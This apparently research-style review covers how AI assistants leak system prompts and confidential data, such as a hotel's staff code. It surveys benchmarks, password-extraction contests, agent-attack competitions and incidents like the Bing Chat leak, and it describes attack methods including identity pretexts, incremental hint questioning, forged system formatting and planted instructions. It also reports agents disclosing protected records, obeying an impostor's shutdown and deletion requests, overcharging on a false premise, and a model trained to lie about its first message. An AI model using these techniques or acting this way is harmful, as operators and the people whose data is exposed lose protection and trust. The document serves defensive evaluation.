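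A logged conversation with Claude Opus 4.5 fits the earlier finding that obvious pressure can make newer models more cautious. When the agent cited transparency guidelines from a US government framework, the model remarked that the request used compliance to imply it should share internal details, and it gave only a partial answer. The agent then asked for slightly more in each of five turns, and the researchers counted the attempt as a success.

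### What a secrecy instruction changed

The researchers also tested whether telling a model to keep its prompt secret makes extraction harder. They gave four models known system prompts in three versions. The first had no protective text, and the second added a sentence asking the model not to share the configuration with users. The third added about 2,500 characters that described the known attack strategies, including claims of developer or auditor access and requests made for documentation purposes, and gave the model a refusal to use.

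| Model | No protection | Plain instruction | Description of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

On average, the plain instruction lowered the similarity to the true prompt by 6.0%, and the description of attacks lowered it by 18.4%. The description helped all four models, but it listed the strategies the agent could use, so it might be less effective against an attacker using a new strategy.

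*Just Ask* concludes that attackers can still extract substantial information, because every score stayed above 0.5. That doesn't follow, because the researchers had built the "true" prompts from the models' own self-descriptions in the earlier experiment. A model that ignored its prompt and described itself as usual would produce something similar. To interpret 0.587, we would need the same model's score without that prompt in its context. If that score were 0.55, the best-protected models would have leaked almost nothing, but if it were 0.2, they would have leaked a good deal.

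The plain instruction had only a small effect, whereas in the experiment by Evertz and colleagues a secrecy rule stopped most simple attempts to steal a key. The results may differ because an attack on a key either gets the key or fails, while a model can describe its guidelines in general terms without an ordinary reader thinking it has revealed anything. The two experiments also used different models and routes of attack. Neither tested requests for a code inside a sample guide entry, so it would be rash to apply either result to the hotel.

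### Company data that leaks without an attacker

An assistant can disclose company data even when nobody is trying to obtain it. In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues tested this with nine models acting as office agents. In one scenario, a data scientist asks the agent to email her department head to request a larger computing budget. The agent searches her messages and finds usage figures and earlier approvals, which the email needs. It also finds complaints about unfair allocation and a record of time spent on video games while the machines were down.

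The benchmark has 125 scenarios of this kind, usually with four items that the message should include and four that it shouldn't. Its standard comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which the same fact may be appropriate to share with one recipient but not another. A language model judged whether the agent's final message disclosed each item, and agreed with human judges in 83% to 91% of cases.

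Fu and colleagues report the share of sensitive items the agent disclosed and the violation rate, which is the share of scenarios in which it disclosed at least one. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Sensitive items disclosed | Violation rate | Needed items included |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
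| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest violation rate of the nine models and Grok-3 the highest. But DeepSeek-R1 also left out almost half of what the recipient needed, so its low rate came partly from sharing less information. Models that included more of the needed information also tended to disclose more sensitive material.

The violation rate depends heavily on how many sensitive items the agent can access. If each of four items leaked independently with a probability of 11.2%, at least one would leak in 1 − 0.888⁴, or about 38%, of scenarios. GPT-5's actual rate was 27.8%, which suggests that its leaks cluster in certain scenarios. When the researchers gave GPT-5 more items of both kinds, the violation rate rose while the share of sensitive items disclosed fell, so the same change could look better or worse depending on which measure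 is reported. The violation rate also magnifies errors by the judge. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of withheld items, an agent that disclosed nothing would still appear to violate privacy in about 19% of scenarios.

When the user stressed that the task was important and asked GPT-5 to be thorough and concrete, it disclosed more sensitive items. When the user also listed relevant sources without first checking them for sensitive content, the violation rate nearly doubled. The user was honest in both versions, which supports the idea that asking for completeness can lead a model to disclose protected information even when the user doesn't assume a false identity. However, the task was usually to write a message to a colleague, not a manual. GPT-5 also included less of the material the task required, despite being asked to be thorough.

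A general instruction to withhold sensitive information reduced GPT-5's violation rate from 27.8% to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of needed items the model included from 93.0% to 81.0%. When asked to consider who was writing to whom and whether each item suited that recipient, the model had a similar violation rate (22.1%) and included slightly more of the needed items (84.9%). More reasoning effort made little difference. Among three versions of GPT-4.1, the larger ones disclosed more, perhaps because they were better at finding details buried in long records.

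These scenarios measure an agent's judgment about what content to include. The sender is entitled to everything the agent finds, and the agent knows who the recipient is, whereas in the hotel case the recipient is an unidentified stranger typing into the chat. The results still matter for testing pretexts, because a model that includes a staff code in a guide entry may have selected material carelessly rather than believed the requester's story. A tester can check by making the same request without the claimed job.

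*CRMArena-Pro* (2025) includes scenarios that test whether AI agents handling sales and customer service recognise a possible disclosure of confidential information and follow the safeguards. Its predecessor, CRMArena, did not test this.

### Unauthorised people who do not lie

The next step up from an accidental leak is a request from someone who is honest about who they are but isn't allowed to have the information. Hemken, Koneru and colleagues (2025) studied such requests in *Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?*, using synthetic emails based on the Enron archive, a large public collection of real company email. In one, a marketing employee asks for a deal's financial details to help plan a campaign. The purpose sounds reasonable, but the rule restricts those details to finance staff, certain executives and auditors, so the model should refuse.

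The researchers assumed that the system had already authenticated everyone, and they excluded forged identities and social engineering. The model only had to allow or deny each request, and the correct answer was to allow half of them and deny the other half. GPT-4o mini was right 90% of the time when given the exact rule and two worked examples, and 85% of the time when given only the examples.

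Twenty-three students on an information security course judged 20 of the requests, and averaged 79% with the rule and 56% without it. Scores without the rule were little better than chance, and Hemken and colleagues conclude that such cases don't really have a correct answer. GPT-4o mini scored higher, but it had generated the emails and their labels, which the researchers warn can inflate its results. Its scores therefore don't show that it understands confidentiality better than people do.

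Llama 3 was right 87% of the time when given only the rule that applied, but 60% of the time when given every rule at once. Conversations were harder than single emails. Without rules or worked examples, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 80% on emails to 63% on dialogues about the same situations. A requester may therefore do better by spreading a pretext over several messages, even if no single message is especially persuasive.

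For *ACCESS DENIED INC*, Fazlija, Orlov and Sikdar (2025) invented a company with 45,233 employees and two access rules: employees may see their own data, and the only other people who may see it are their supervisor and human resources staff. With each question, the models received the system's identification of the user, the relevant employee's record and five other records. The researchers asked each of seven models 10,500 questions, half of them from users with no right to the answer.

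The models leaked information in response to between 17% (GPT-4o mini) and 75% (Llama 3.3 70B) of unauthorised requests. The users asked how old a colleague was or who supervised them, without trying to persuade the model to answer. Llama 3.3 also answered 98% of authorised requests correctly, so it seems to have answered nearly everyone.

GPT-4o mini's low leak rate of 17% can mislead for a different reason. The scoring required an exact refusal sentence and counted most other replies as errors, so only 35% of the model's replies to unauthorised requests were marked correct and 48% were marked as errors. Counting those errors as leaks would have raised its leak rate to 65%.

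Models handled some kinds of data much better than others under the same two rules. GPT-4o handled 99.9% of salary questions correctly but only 61% of questions about departments, and Grok-2 scored 100% and 62%. Perhaps models treat salaries as private and department names as harmless, whatever the operator has written. They may treat a staff discount code more like a department name than a salary, and if so, they might need a very explicit instruction to protect it.

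### False claims to be another employee

Fazlija and colleagues also tested the deception most relevant to the hotel, which they call the lying scenario. The user claims to be a different employee and asks for "my" salary. The published percentages imply about 750 such questions per model. The table compares them with the other salary questions, which came from both authorised and unauthorised users.

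| Model | Other salary questions handled correctly | False identity handled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.9% | 44.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.2% | 50.7% |
| Grok-2 | 100% | 49.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.4% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill Qwen 32B | 87.1% | 13.6% |
| Phi-4 | 88.7% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45.1% | 3.7% |

Every model did at least 41 percentage points worse when the user lied. GPT-4o and Grok-2 made almost no mistakes on the other salary questions, and the totals suggest that about half of those questions came from people with no right to an answer. Both models could therefore protect a salary from someone who asked for it openly, but they failed about half the time when the person falsely claimed the salary was their own.

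The lie should also have been easy to catch, because the system prompt stated which employee the application had verified, a record the hotel's assistant doesn't have. But a truthful employee asking for their own salary would use nearly the same words, so a model has to detect that two names don't match. Some failures may have come from careless reading rather than from accepting the claim.

The result is also hard to interpret because the study doesn't report results separately for its two kinds of wording. Three of the seven wordings were ordinary introductions, and the other four imitated the exclamation marks or the verification notice that the system prompt used to identify users. The forged notices might account for most of the failures, in which case the experiment mainly shows the role confusion that Ye and colleagues studied. To measure the effect of an unsupported claim, a tester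 would have to score the ordinary introductions alone.

The published figures also conflict. The appendix gives Grok-2 a score of 17.4% in the lying scenario, not 49.9%, and its rows for the open models repeat the results for authorised requests. The scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini differ by less than three points between the two tables. All seven models are from 2024 or early 2025, so these percentages don't describe current assistants, but they are direct evidence that a false identity can get past a written access rule.

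### Recovering a secret from many small answers

An attacker who gets no direct answer can ask for clues. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (Balashov, Ponomarova and Zhai, 2025) describes an attacker trying to learn a nine-digit project code from a company assistant. The attacker first asks about the code's format, then whether the first digit is 5 or higher. If the assistant refuses, the attacker uses the pretext of debugging the naming system and asks only whether a digit above 5 would cause a sorting problem.

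Information theory gives a minimum for the number of questions. A code with nine random digits has 10⁹ possible values, so the attacker's initial uncertainty, H(S), is log₂ 10⁹, or about 30 bits. If each answer reveals at most b bits, the number of answers T must satisfy

T ≥ H(S) ÷ b

A truthful yes or no reveals at most one bit, so the attacker needs about 30 answers. Wrong answers slow the attack but don't necessarily stop it. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, each reveals at most 0.53 bits, and the minimum rises to about 57 answers. A predictable secret takes far fewer answers. If the hotel always uses one of 20 familiar words as its staff code, five truthful answers are enough.

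These calculations don't show how often an assistant will answer. Balashov and colleagues report that an attacker reconstructed a confidential 500-word report with 90% accuracy in 20 turns. That is more than 20 correct words per turn, so the assistant must have reproduced passages rather than only confirmed guesses. The deployment was simulated, using a hypothetical company, and the paper's graph of leakage per question is illustrative and not based on measurements. The reported result is therefore much weaker evidence than the benchmark results on named models.

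In another tactic, the attacker claims to have the report with one word blacked out and asks the assistant to suggest the missing word. A model can often guess a word from the rest of the sentence, even if it has never seen the report. A fair test would also ask a copy of the assistant that has no access to the report, and count only the difference in accuracy between the two.

Scoring each reply separately can also miss attacks of this kind. An exact-match test could check all 30 answers about the project code and record no leak because none contains the full code, even though the attacker could now work it out from the answers combined.

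## Public contests and reported incidents

Researchers or their software chose the requests in the extraction tests, while public contests show what other people try. The organisers give a model a secret to keep or a rule to follow, invite anyone to make it reveal the secret or break the rule, and record what participants type.

### Games in which players extract a password

Immersive Labs, a cybersecurity training company, ran a contest from June to September 2023 in which players tried to make a bot reveal a password at each of ten increasingly difficult levels. Immersive Labs (2024) reports that 88% of participants beat at least one level and 17% beat all ten. Successful tricks included asking for the password inside a poem or story and altering the bot's original instructions.

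About 34,555 people probably took part in the challenge. The press release describes that many participants as "completing the entire challenge", and eSecurity Planet's *Immersive Labs Study Reveals AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability in Bots* repeats the claim. But that many people would have needed at least 345,550 submissions to beat all ten levels, and the company counted only 316,637. If the figure instead covers everyone who played, about 5,900 people beat every level, and the average player made nine submissions.

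The security company Lakera has run a similar game, Gandalf, since May 2023, and more than a million people have played it. *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) analysed a special version that ran for about five weeks in late 2024, when 15,448 players sent 279,675 prompts. Players couldn't choose the easiest model, because the game randomly assigned each of them one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini or GPT-4) and one of three tasks: general chat, summarising text, or conversation about a single topic.

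The system prompt contains a password, and a player wins a level by typing it into a separate box. Scoring wins this way catches disguised leaks that exact matching would miss. The table shows the ranges of results across the three models for general chat.

| Protection | Sessions in which the player got the password | Average prompts in successful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89–90% | 1.4–1.5 |
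| One sentence forbidding the model to tell anyone | 62–80% | 4–7 |
| That sentence and a filter for certain words | 34–57% | 16–22 |
| That sentence and a second model checking the exchange | 44–85% | 4–16 |
| A long prompt describing likely tricks | 7–18% | 28–35 |

Players reached the last three levels only after beating the one-sentence rule, so the rates for those levels come from a more skilled or persistent group. The averages also leave out everyone who gave up. Even so, most people who faced the one-sentence rule got past it, usually within a few prompts. The hotel's assistant has about the same level of protection, though it may run on a better model.

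When Pfister and colleagues sent ordinary, unrelated requests to GPT-3.5 with no secrecy rule, it openly revealed the password in 3.9% of its replies. Adding the one-sentence rule reduced this to zero, though the rule didn't stop most users who were looking for the password.

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes a game in which players write both defences and attacks. Each player guards a simulated bank account with instructions that tell GPT-3.5 Turbo to grant access only to someone who enters the right code. Other players send messages to the account and take part of its balance if they get in. The researchers published 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences. Players often wrote the access code into their instructions, which encouraged attackers to extract the instructions first and then enter the code.

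### How often players used a pretext

Work pretexts are hard to count in these games because the researchers grouped the prompts by broader features. Pfister and colleagues used nine categories, which a classifier assigned after the researchers had labelled between 100 and 200 prompts for each. The persuasion category includes claims to be an administrator, but also pleas on behalf of a sick grandmother and arguments that telling the password would make it more confidential. Even an accurate success rate for persuasion would therefore not measure how often posing as a colleague works.

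Pfister and colleagues wanted to compare the categories fairly. Players use different tactics on different levels, so a tactic that is popular on easy levels would look better than it is. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how often each tactic would succeed if players used it across the same mix of levels and models:

adjusted success of tactic a = Σ P(d) × P(success | a, d)

Here d is a combination of level and model, P(d) is its share of the mix, and the sum runs over all combinations. Among the most successful categories for general chat and single-topic conversation, Pfister and colleagues name requests for partial information (such as a hint or a rhyme), indirect requests for the password, and requests for fiction that contains it, but not persuasion.

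The adjustment doesn't account for players' skill. Perhaps beginners claim to be administrators while experienced players ask for rhymes, so the difference in success may partly reflect who used each tactic. The analysis also covers only the last prompt each player sent at each level, which leaves out any earlier messages that helped.

A tactic's effect also depended on the task. Telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions had an adjusted success rate of about 20% in general chat and 50% in summarising. Pfister and colleagues explain that the summarising model is supposed to treat the player's text as material to summarise, so the player first has to make it treat the text as an instruction. In general chat, where the model already answers the player, the successful tactics exploited ambiguity in what it was allowed to say. For example, giving a rhyme for the password arguably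 doesn't reveal it. This fits the explanation that a model may leak a secret while following the literal wording of the operator's rule.

Toyer and colleagues used a program to group 3,912 successful attacks by vocabulary, and identified 16 strategies. None is a false claim about the attacker's identity. One strategy, asking the model to write code, pseudocode or a manual, resembles documentation framing. It accounts for 126 attacks (3%), with no separate figure for manuals.

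The counts for all 16 strategies add up to 1,839, so at least 53% of the successful attacks have no named strategy, and some of those may have used a false job or purpose. Toyer and colleagues call the counts very rough. They also found that the popular tactics changed over time. At first most players simply asked. Later they adopted a particular role-play, and after that a rare word fragment that GPT-3.5 Turbo handled badly. Players copied attacks that had succeeded against their own accounts, so a tactic's popularity partly reflects copying.

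The rules of these games also had few exceptions that a pretext could exploit. Gandalf's one-sentence rule for general chat forbids the model to tell anyone the password "under any circumstances", so it still covers a player who claims to be an administrator. In Tensor Trust, access is supposed to depend only on the code, not on who enters it. The hotel's rule, however, covers only guests, so someone posing as an employee might succeed there even if persuasion did badly in Gandalf.

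### Contests against agents with tools

Gray Swan, which runs contests for attacking AI systems, held one with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Contestants competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents that worked in simulated businesses and had written rules to follow. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded.

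In one scenario, the agent acts as a medical clerk that can look up the records of 100 patients. Its system prompt gives the current user's ID and forbids it to retrieve or disclose anyone else's record. The participant has to obtain another patient's information. The scenario resembles the false-identity test by Fazlija and colleagues, in which the model also had a verified identity to compare with the user's claims.

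For breaches of confidentiality, the success rate was 7.8% when participants messaged the agent directly and 29.8% when they planted text in material it read. The hotel request was a direct message. Each of the published example scenarios uses only one of the two routes, and the scenarios may differ in difficulty, so planted text isn't necessarily almost four times as effective.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes three common strategies. Participants imitated a system prompt's formatting to change the rules, wrote text that looked like the agent's own reasoning, or pretended that a new session had begun with different details. The first two rely on the confusion about roles that Ye and colleagues measured. The third is closer to an authority claim, since session details can include who the user is. But a participant who forges a session record is imitating the application,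 while the requester at the hotel only makes a false claim about their job.

A submission that the organisers considered invalid is more like the training-guide request. The agent sold medicines and was not allowed to charge more than $35 for a vial of insulin. Participants had to make it knowingly break this rule by selling 1,250 vials for at least $350 each. In this submission, the participant wrote like a colleague, telling the agent that "we have introduced" a new insulin ten times as concentrated, so the maximum price was now $350. The agent reported the sale at that price and said it was within the regulations.

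The automated judge counted this as a success. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* lists it as a false positive because the agent thought the price was permitted, while the scenario required it to overcharge deliberately. That condition is reasonable for a test of deliberate wrongdoing, but it excludes attacks in which a false fact makes a forbidden action look allowed. The medical clerk scenario had no such condition, so a disclosed record would have counted whatever the agent's reason. Tests of the hotel's assistant should likewise count any disclosure of the code, since the code is exposed even if the model judged the disclosure to be proper.

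Gray Swan then held a contest devoted to planted text. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. In the hotel case, the attacker is the user, so the result doesn't need to be hidden.

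Unlike a stranger, participants in this second contest could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. But they had only one turn, so they couldn't begin with an innocent outline and ask for more later. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Gray Swan has repeated the contest with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026.

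### What the success rates measure

The security company Pangea ran another contest, in which more than 800 participants tried to get past protections in three virtual rooms. BetaNews' *GenAI vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that about one attempt in ten got past basic protections. The table compares five contests, and its last column shows why their headline figures can't be ranked.

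| Contest | Players | Attempts | Attempts per player | Published or implied success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersive Labs | 34,555 | 316,637 | 9 | 88% of players beat at least one level |
| Gandalf, late 2024 | 15,448 | 279,675 | 18 | 62% of players in general chat beat the one-sentence rule |
| Pangea | Over 800 | Nearly 330,000 | About 400 | About 10% of attempts passed basic protections |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million | About 900 | 12.7% on average, per user session |
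| Gray Swan, planted text | 464 | 271,588 | 585 | 3.2% of attempts |

The share of players who succeed at least once is normally much larger than the share of attempts that succeed. If every submission to the Immersive Labs bot had the same 21% chance of success, 88% of players would succeed at least once in nine tries. The bot could therefore have resisted most requests even though 88% of players succeeded.

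The success rate for a single contest depends on what the organisers count. In Gray Swan's contest with planted text, participants could read the agent's reply to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They submitted 67,634 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. That is 12.8% of submissions but 3.2% of all attempts. In the 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded (62,000 of 1.8 million), but the published average is 12.7%, presumably because it counts sessions, which can each contain many attempts.

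BetaNews reports that a prompt that had failed in Pangea's contest could succeed when resubmitted unchanged, because the models' replies vary. At a success rate of 0.5%, someone who made 585 attempts could expect about three successes. In Gray Swan's second contest, the number of successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts.

Players also choose to take part, and those who enjoy it or do well are more likely to continue. Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced their results. The average hotel guest would do worse than these players. A determined outsider might do better in one respect, because they could research the hotel first, as Winkler and Dealy's callers did with companies, while a contest bot has no real workplace to research.

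The age of the models also limits the comparison, especially of exact percentages. The Immersive Labs bot ran on the 2023 version of ChatGPT, and the two password games used OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models are not necessarily safer, since in both Gray Swan contests a model's capability was only weakly related to its resistance to attack, and every model tested failed at least some of the time.

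On the page promoting its contest results, *Unveiling the Dark Side of GenAI* (2024), Immersive Labs warns organisations that they are at "immediate risk". The contest supports the narrower conclusion that people without security training could get a password out of a lightly protected bot when they knew it had one and could keep trying. A contest can't measure how often customers try this on a company's assistant, because everyone who enters has agreed to attack.

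### Who obtained Bing Chat's instructions

Reported incidents can show what happens in products people use, but they are a poor sample of all incidents. If the hotel's assistant wrote the staff code into a training guide, the conversation would look like ordinary office work, and the hotel might never notice. Even if it did, it would have little reason to announce the leak. But people who extract a famous chatbot's instructions out of curiosity usually want to share them publicly.

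Microsoft opened a preview of its chatbot Bing Chat on 7 February 2023. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, used a prompt injection to obtain what appeared to be its system prompt. The text contained the chatbot's internal name, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. On 9 February Marvin von Hagen also obtained the instructions and posted them on Twitter.

Press accounts from the time describe von Hagen as posing as a developer at OpenAI, which had supplied the model. Liu first told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions, without claiming any special identity, so the pretext was not necessary for the leak. It may have helped von Hagen, but one successful conversation can't show how much, since the same request might have worked without it.

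The two versions supported each other but did not prove that either was genuine. A model can give consistent answers that are wrong, as the 41 extractions in *Just Ask* show, and von Hagen made his attempt after Liu had published his findings. On 14 February, Microsoft's director of communications, Caitlin Roulston, confirmed to The Verge that Liu's attack worked and that the instructions were genuine. Microsoft's confirmation makes this case more certain than most laboratory extractions from commercial models.

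The leak revealed rules of behaviour and a code name that Microsoft said it was phasing out, but no customer records or passwords. Ten days after the launch, following reports of hostile and bizarre replies, Microsoft limited conversations to five turns and made the application end a chat if the user asked about the chatbot's feelings. These limits did not remove the reliance on a secrecy instruction, the underlying weakness that allowed the leak without a separate software fault.

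### An email about staff administration

OpenAI has published an example from 2025, which outside security researchers reported to the company, in which the attacker poses as someone doing routine office work. The attacker's email refers to restructuring materials that the recipient supposedly asked about at a meeting the week before, then lists tasks such as finishing descriptions of open jobs and checking budgets with the finance department.

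One task on the list is to find an employee's name and address. The email says that the recipient's AI assistant is fully authorised to retrieve staff profiles and should submit the details to a compliance system, which is really an outside address. The attack worked 50% of the time when a user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails for information about a new employee process.

This email combines a claimed business purpose with an authority claim and places both among harmless-looking tasks. The authority claim is unusual because it concerns the assistant's permissions rather than the sender's rank. A human employee would probably find it strange if a colleague wrote to them about what their software is allowed to do. An agent has to determine whether an email can grant permission, which the instruction hierarchy rules out.

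The user's request may also have contributed, because the user told the agent to check every source that could supply information about the new employee process. This gave the agent a reason to follow up an email about that process. The planted messages that Korgul and colleagues reworded to fit the user's task had the same advantage.

OpenAI doesn't report how many trials the 50% is based on, or what happened when testers removed the claim of authorisation. The figure shows that the whole email could work, but not how much the office setting and the claimed permission each contributed. The source describes a test and gives no indication that a criminal used the email to steal a real employee's details.

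For the data to leave, the agent had to accept the email's instructions and the application had to let it send the details to an outside address. OpenAI says its models refuse most attacks of this kind that it knows about. When a model doesn't refuse, a separate check is supposed to detect that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party, and block the transfer or ask the user to confirm it. This check wouldn't help the hotel in the same way, because the hotel's assistant discloses the code in a reply to the person in the chat, whom the hotel wants it to answer.

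### A copied display name

The final case, from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), involves an agent on Discord, a chat platform where users can change their display name but keep a permanent user ID. Someone other than the agent's owner changed their display name to match the owner's and asked for privileged actions. The agent accepted the false identity even though evidence against it was available.

The agent checked the user ID and detected the deception in the channel where the two had already been talking. The impostor then opened a new private channel under the same false name. The agent accepted the false identity there and, according to the case summary, complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. A caption in the paper describes the agent only as preparing privileged actions, so some of these actions may not have been carried out.

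The result of this staged test comes from the people who ran it. The case summary doesn't mention a disclosed secret, but an impostor with administrator access could presumably go on to read whatever the agent can read.

The impostor added only a false name, but it worked because of how the agent had been set up. The evidence needed to reject the claim existed both times, since a person's user ID stays the same in a new channel. *Agents of Chaos* suggests adding the owner's permanent ID to the agent's system instructions, so that the agent can check the sender's ID against it in every channel. It also warns that this is harder when an agent works across several platforms that don't share a reliable ID.

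That suggestion would give the agent something to check, but the failures in Fazlija and colleagues' false-identity test suggest that the agent might not check it. The comparison is safest in ordinary software that runs before the agent receives the request, because a program that compares two ID numbers returns the same result in private and public channels.

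## Defences, their measured effect and their cost

Most defences for assistants depend on a model judging what it reads. Developers can train the assistant to judge better, and operators can have a second model inspect requests and replies. Operators can also restrict what the assistant can read or send, so that a wrong judgement does less harm.

### Training models to rank instructions

In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI argued that prompt injection, jailbreaks and prompt extraction all work because models often give a stranger's text the same priority as the operator's. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-priority instructions only when they fit the higher-priority ones. For example, an assistant that sells cars should obey a customer who asks it to speak Spanish, but ignore one who tells it to sell a car for a dollar.

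Instruction-hierarchy training taught the model to obey instructions by splitting a request such as "write a 20-line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placing the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy, and rewarding the reply that the whole request would have received. When the model was meant to ignore an instruction, it was trained to answer as if it had never seen that instruction, or to refuse if no sensible answer remained.

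The training examples on prompt extraction taught the model to refuse explicit requests for its system prompt but still answer basic questions, such as whether it had a web browser. Its defence against extraction improved by 63%. Its resistance to jailbreaks rose by more than 30%, although the training data did not include them. The model also began to refuse or ignore some harmless requests. One of the training answers taught it to protect the prompt by falsely telling a user who asked about the first message of the chat that their question was the first message.

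This method would have an unclear effect on how a model handles the training-guide request. Writing a guide for new staff fits the hotel's purposes if a trainer asks for it but conflicts with them if a stranger does. A developer writing the training example would have to choose the right answer without knowing who was asking.

Researchers have since refined the ranking and the training examples. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five levels and trains the model to separate good replies from bad ones by a wider margin when the conflicting levels are further apart. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) takes pairs of text-processing instructions and runs each instruction as a program to produce the right and wrong replies. A finer ranking still doesn't help a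 model determine whether a user works at the hotel.

In later work from OpenAI, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the company's ranking as a formula. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the set that the i-th source allows, counting from the highest-ranked. The model works down the ranking:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

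If the hotel forbids the code outright, every reply without the code is allowed. The user wants a sample guide entry, and one with a blank in place of the code satisfies both the hotel and the user, so the formula selects it. But the hotel's actual rule covers only guests, so if the model believes that the requester is an employee, an entry containing the code is allowed too. The pretext affects how the sets of acceptable replies are determined, which happens before the formula is applied.

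For training, Guo and colleagues wrote simple tasks, such as protecting a four-digit PIN, and a short program to check each reply. An attacking model without safety training drafted a message, tested it on the model in training, and revised it. After this training, GPT-5 Mini's average score across 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The researchers then hired 127 people to attack it. Each person worked on ten combinations of task and system, and those who succeeded on a combination shared a bounty, usually $510.

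| Model attacked | Tasks on which the person succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini after training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| The same, with a second model checking replies | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

The improved model was much better at resisting attackers who had money at stake and could adapt, but they still succeeded in about one in nine assignments. An attacking model that the researchers trained against the improved model got steadily better at beating it, though progress was slower when a second model checked the replies.

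The study has no separate results for false claims to be staff. Its Impersonation test uses forged system messages that give the attacker authority, which is closer to the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. The attacking model could pose as a colleague or an auditor, so some of the training attacks may well have included false claims to be staff. Like Gandalf's one-sentence rule, though, the PIN rule has no exception that an attacker could claim by posing as a colleague. The results are therefore good evidence that training helps a model keep a rule with no exceptions, but much weaker evidence that it helps with a rule that exempts employees.

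### Developers' rules on what to believe

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the published Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to obey operators and users except where an instruction falls into categories that require a refusal or a safer answer. Those exceptions cover instructions that could cause harm, such as a request for help with a violent act. Whether the assistant should disclose a staff discount depends instead on how the Model Spec ranks operators and users, and therefore on whether the requester is a guest.

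*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first draft of the Spec from 2024, quotes a rule that the assistant should treat quoted passages, attached files and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions in them as information. Suppose the requester at the hotel pastes in a memo in which a supposed manager approves the training guide. Under this rule, the assistant would not have to obey the memo, but it could still read it as evidence that a manager approved, which would be enough for a forged memo to work.

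A rule about what a model should believe would have to specify how much weight to give an unsupported statement. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026, and the changes include a clarification of how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The announcement doesn't mention claims of identity, but a stranger's claimed job title is an unsupported premise in the ordinary sense.

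The hotel can close the gap in its own rule, without waiting for a developer to settle this, by telling the assistant to treat everyone in the public chat as a guest, whatever they say about themselves. The model may still fail to follow that instruction, as happened with the secrecy rules in *Just Ask*.

### Detecting attempts before the assistant answers

An operator can also screen messages before they reach the assistant. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvGuard, a detector that examines only what the user types.

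AdvGuard first uses a small language model to score each message for signs of prompt extraction, such as a demand for hidden rules or an order to repeat text, and blocks any message that scores above 0.8. It then links each remaining message to the most similar earlier one in the session, if the two are similar enough, so repeated rephrasings of the same question form a large cluster. A statistical test picks out unusually large clusters, and a neural network trained on cluster shapes decides whether each one comes from an attacker or a legitimate user, such as someone revising an essay.

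Nayan and colleagues mixed attacks from four published methods into streams of harmless messages. AdvGuard caught 91% to 100% of the attack messages and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. PromptGuard, which examines one message at a time, caught about 35% of the attacks from one method. In another test, two attack methods that adapt to each reply recovered the exact system prompt in at most 1% of cases with AdvGuard running and in 73% to 95% without it. The protected models were small open models, including GPT-2 from 2019.

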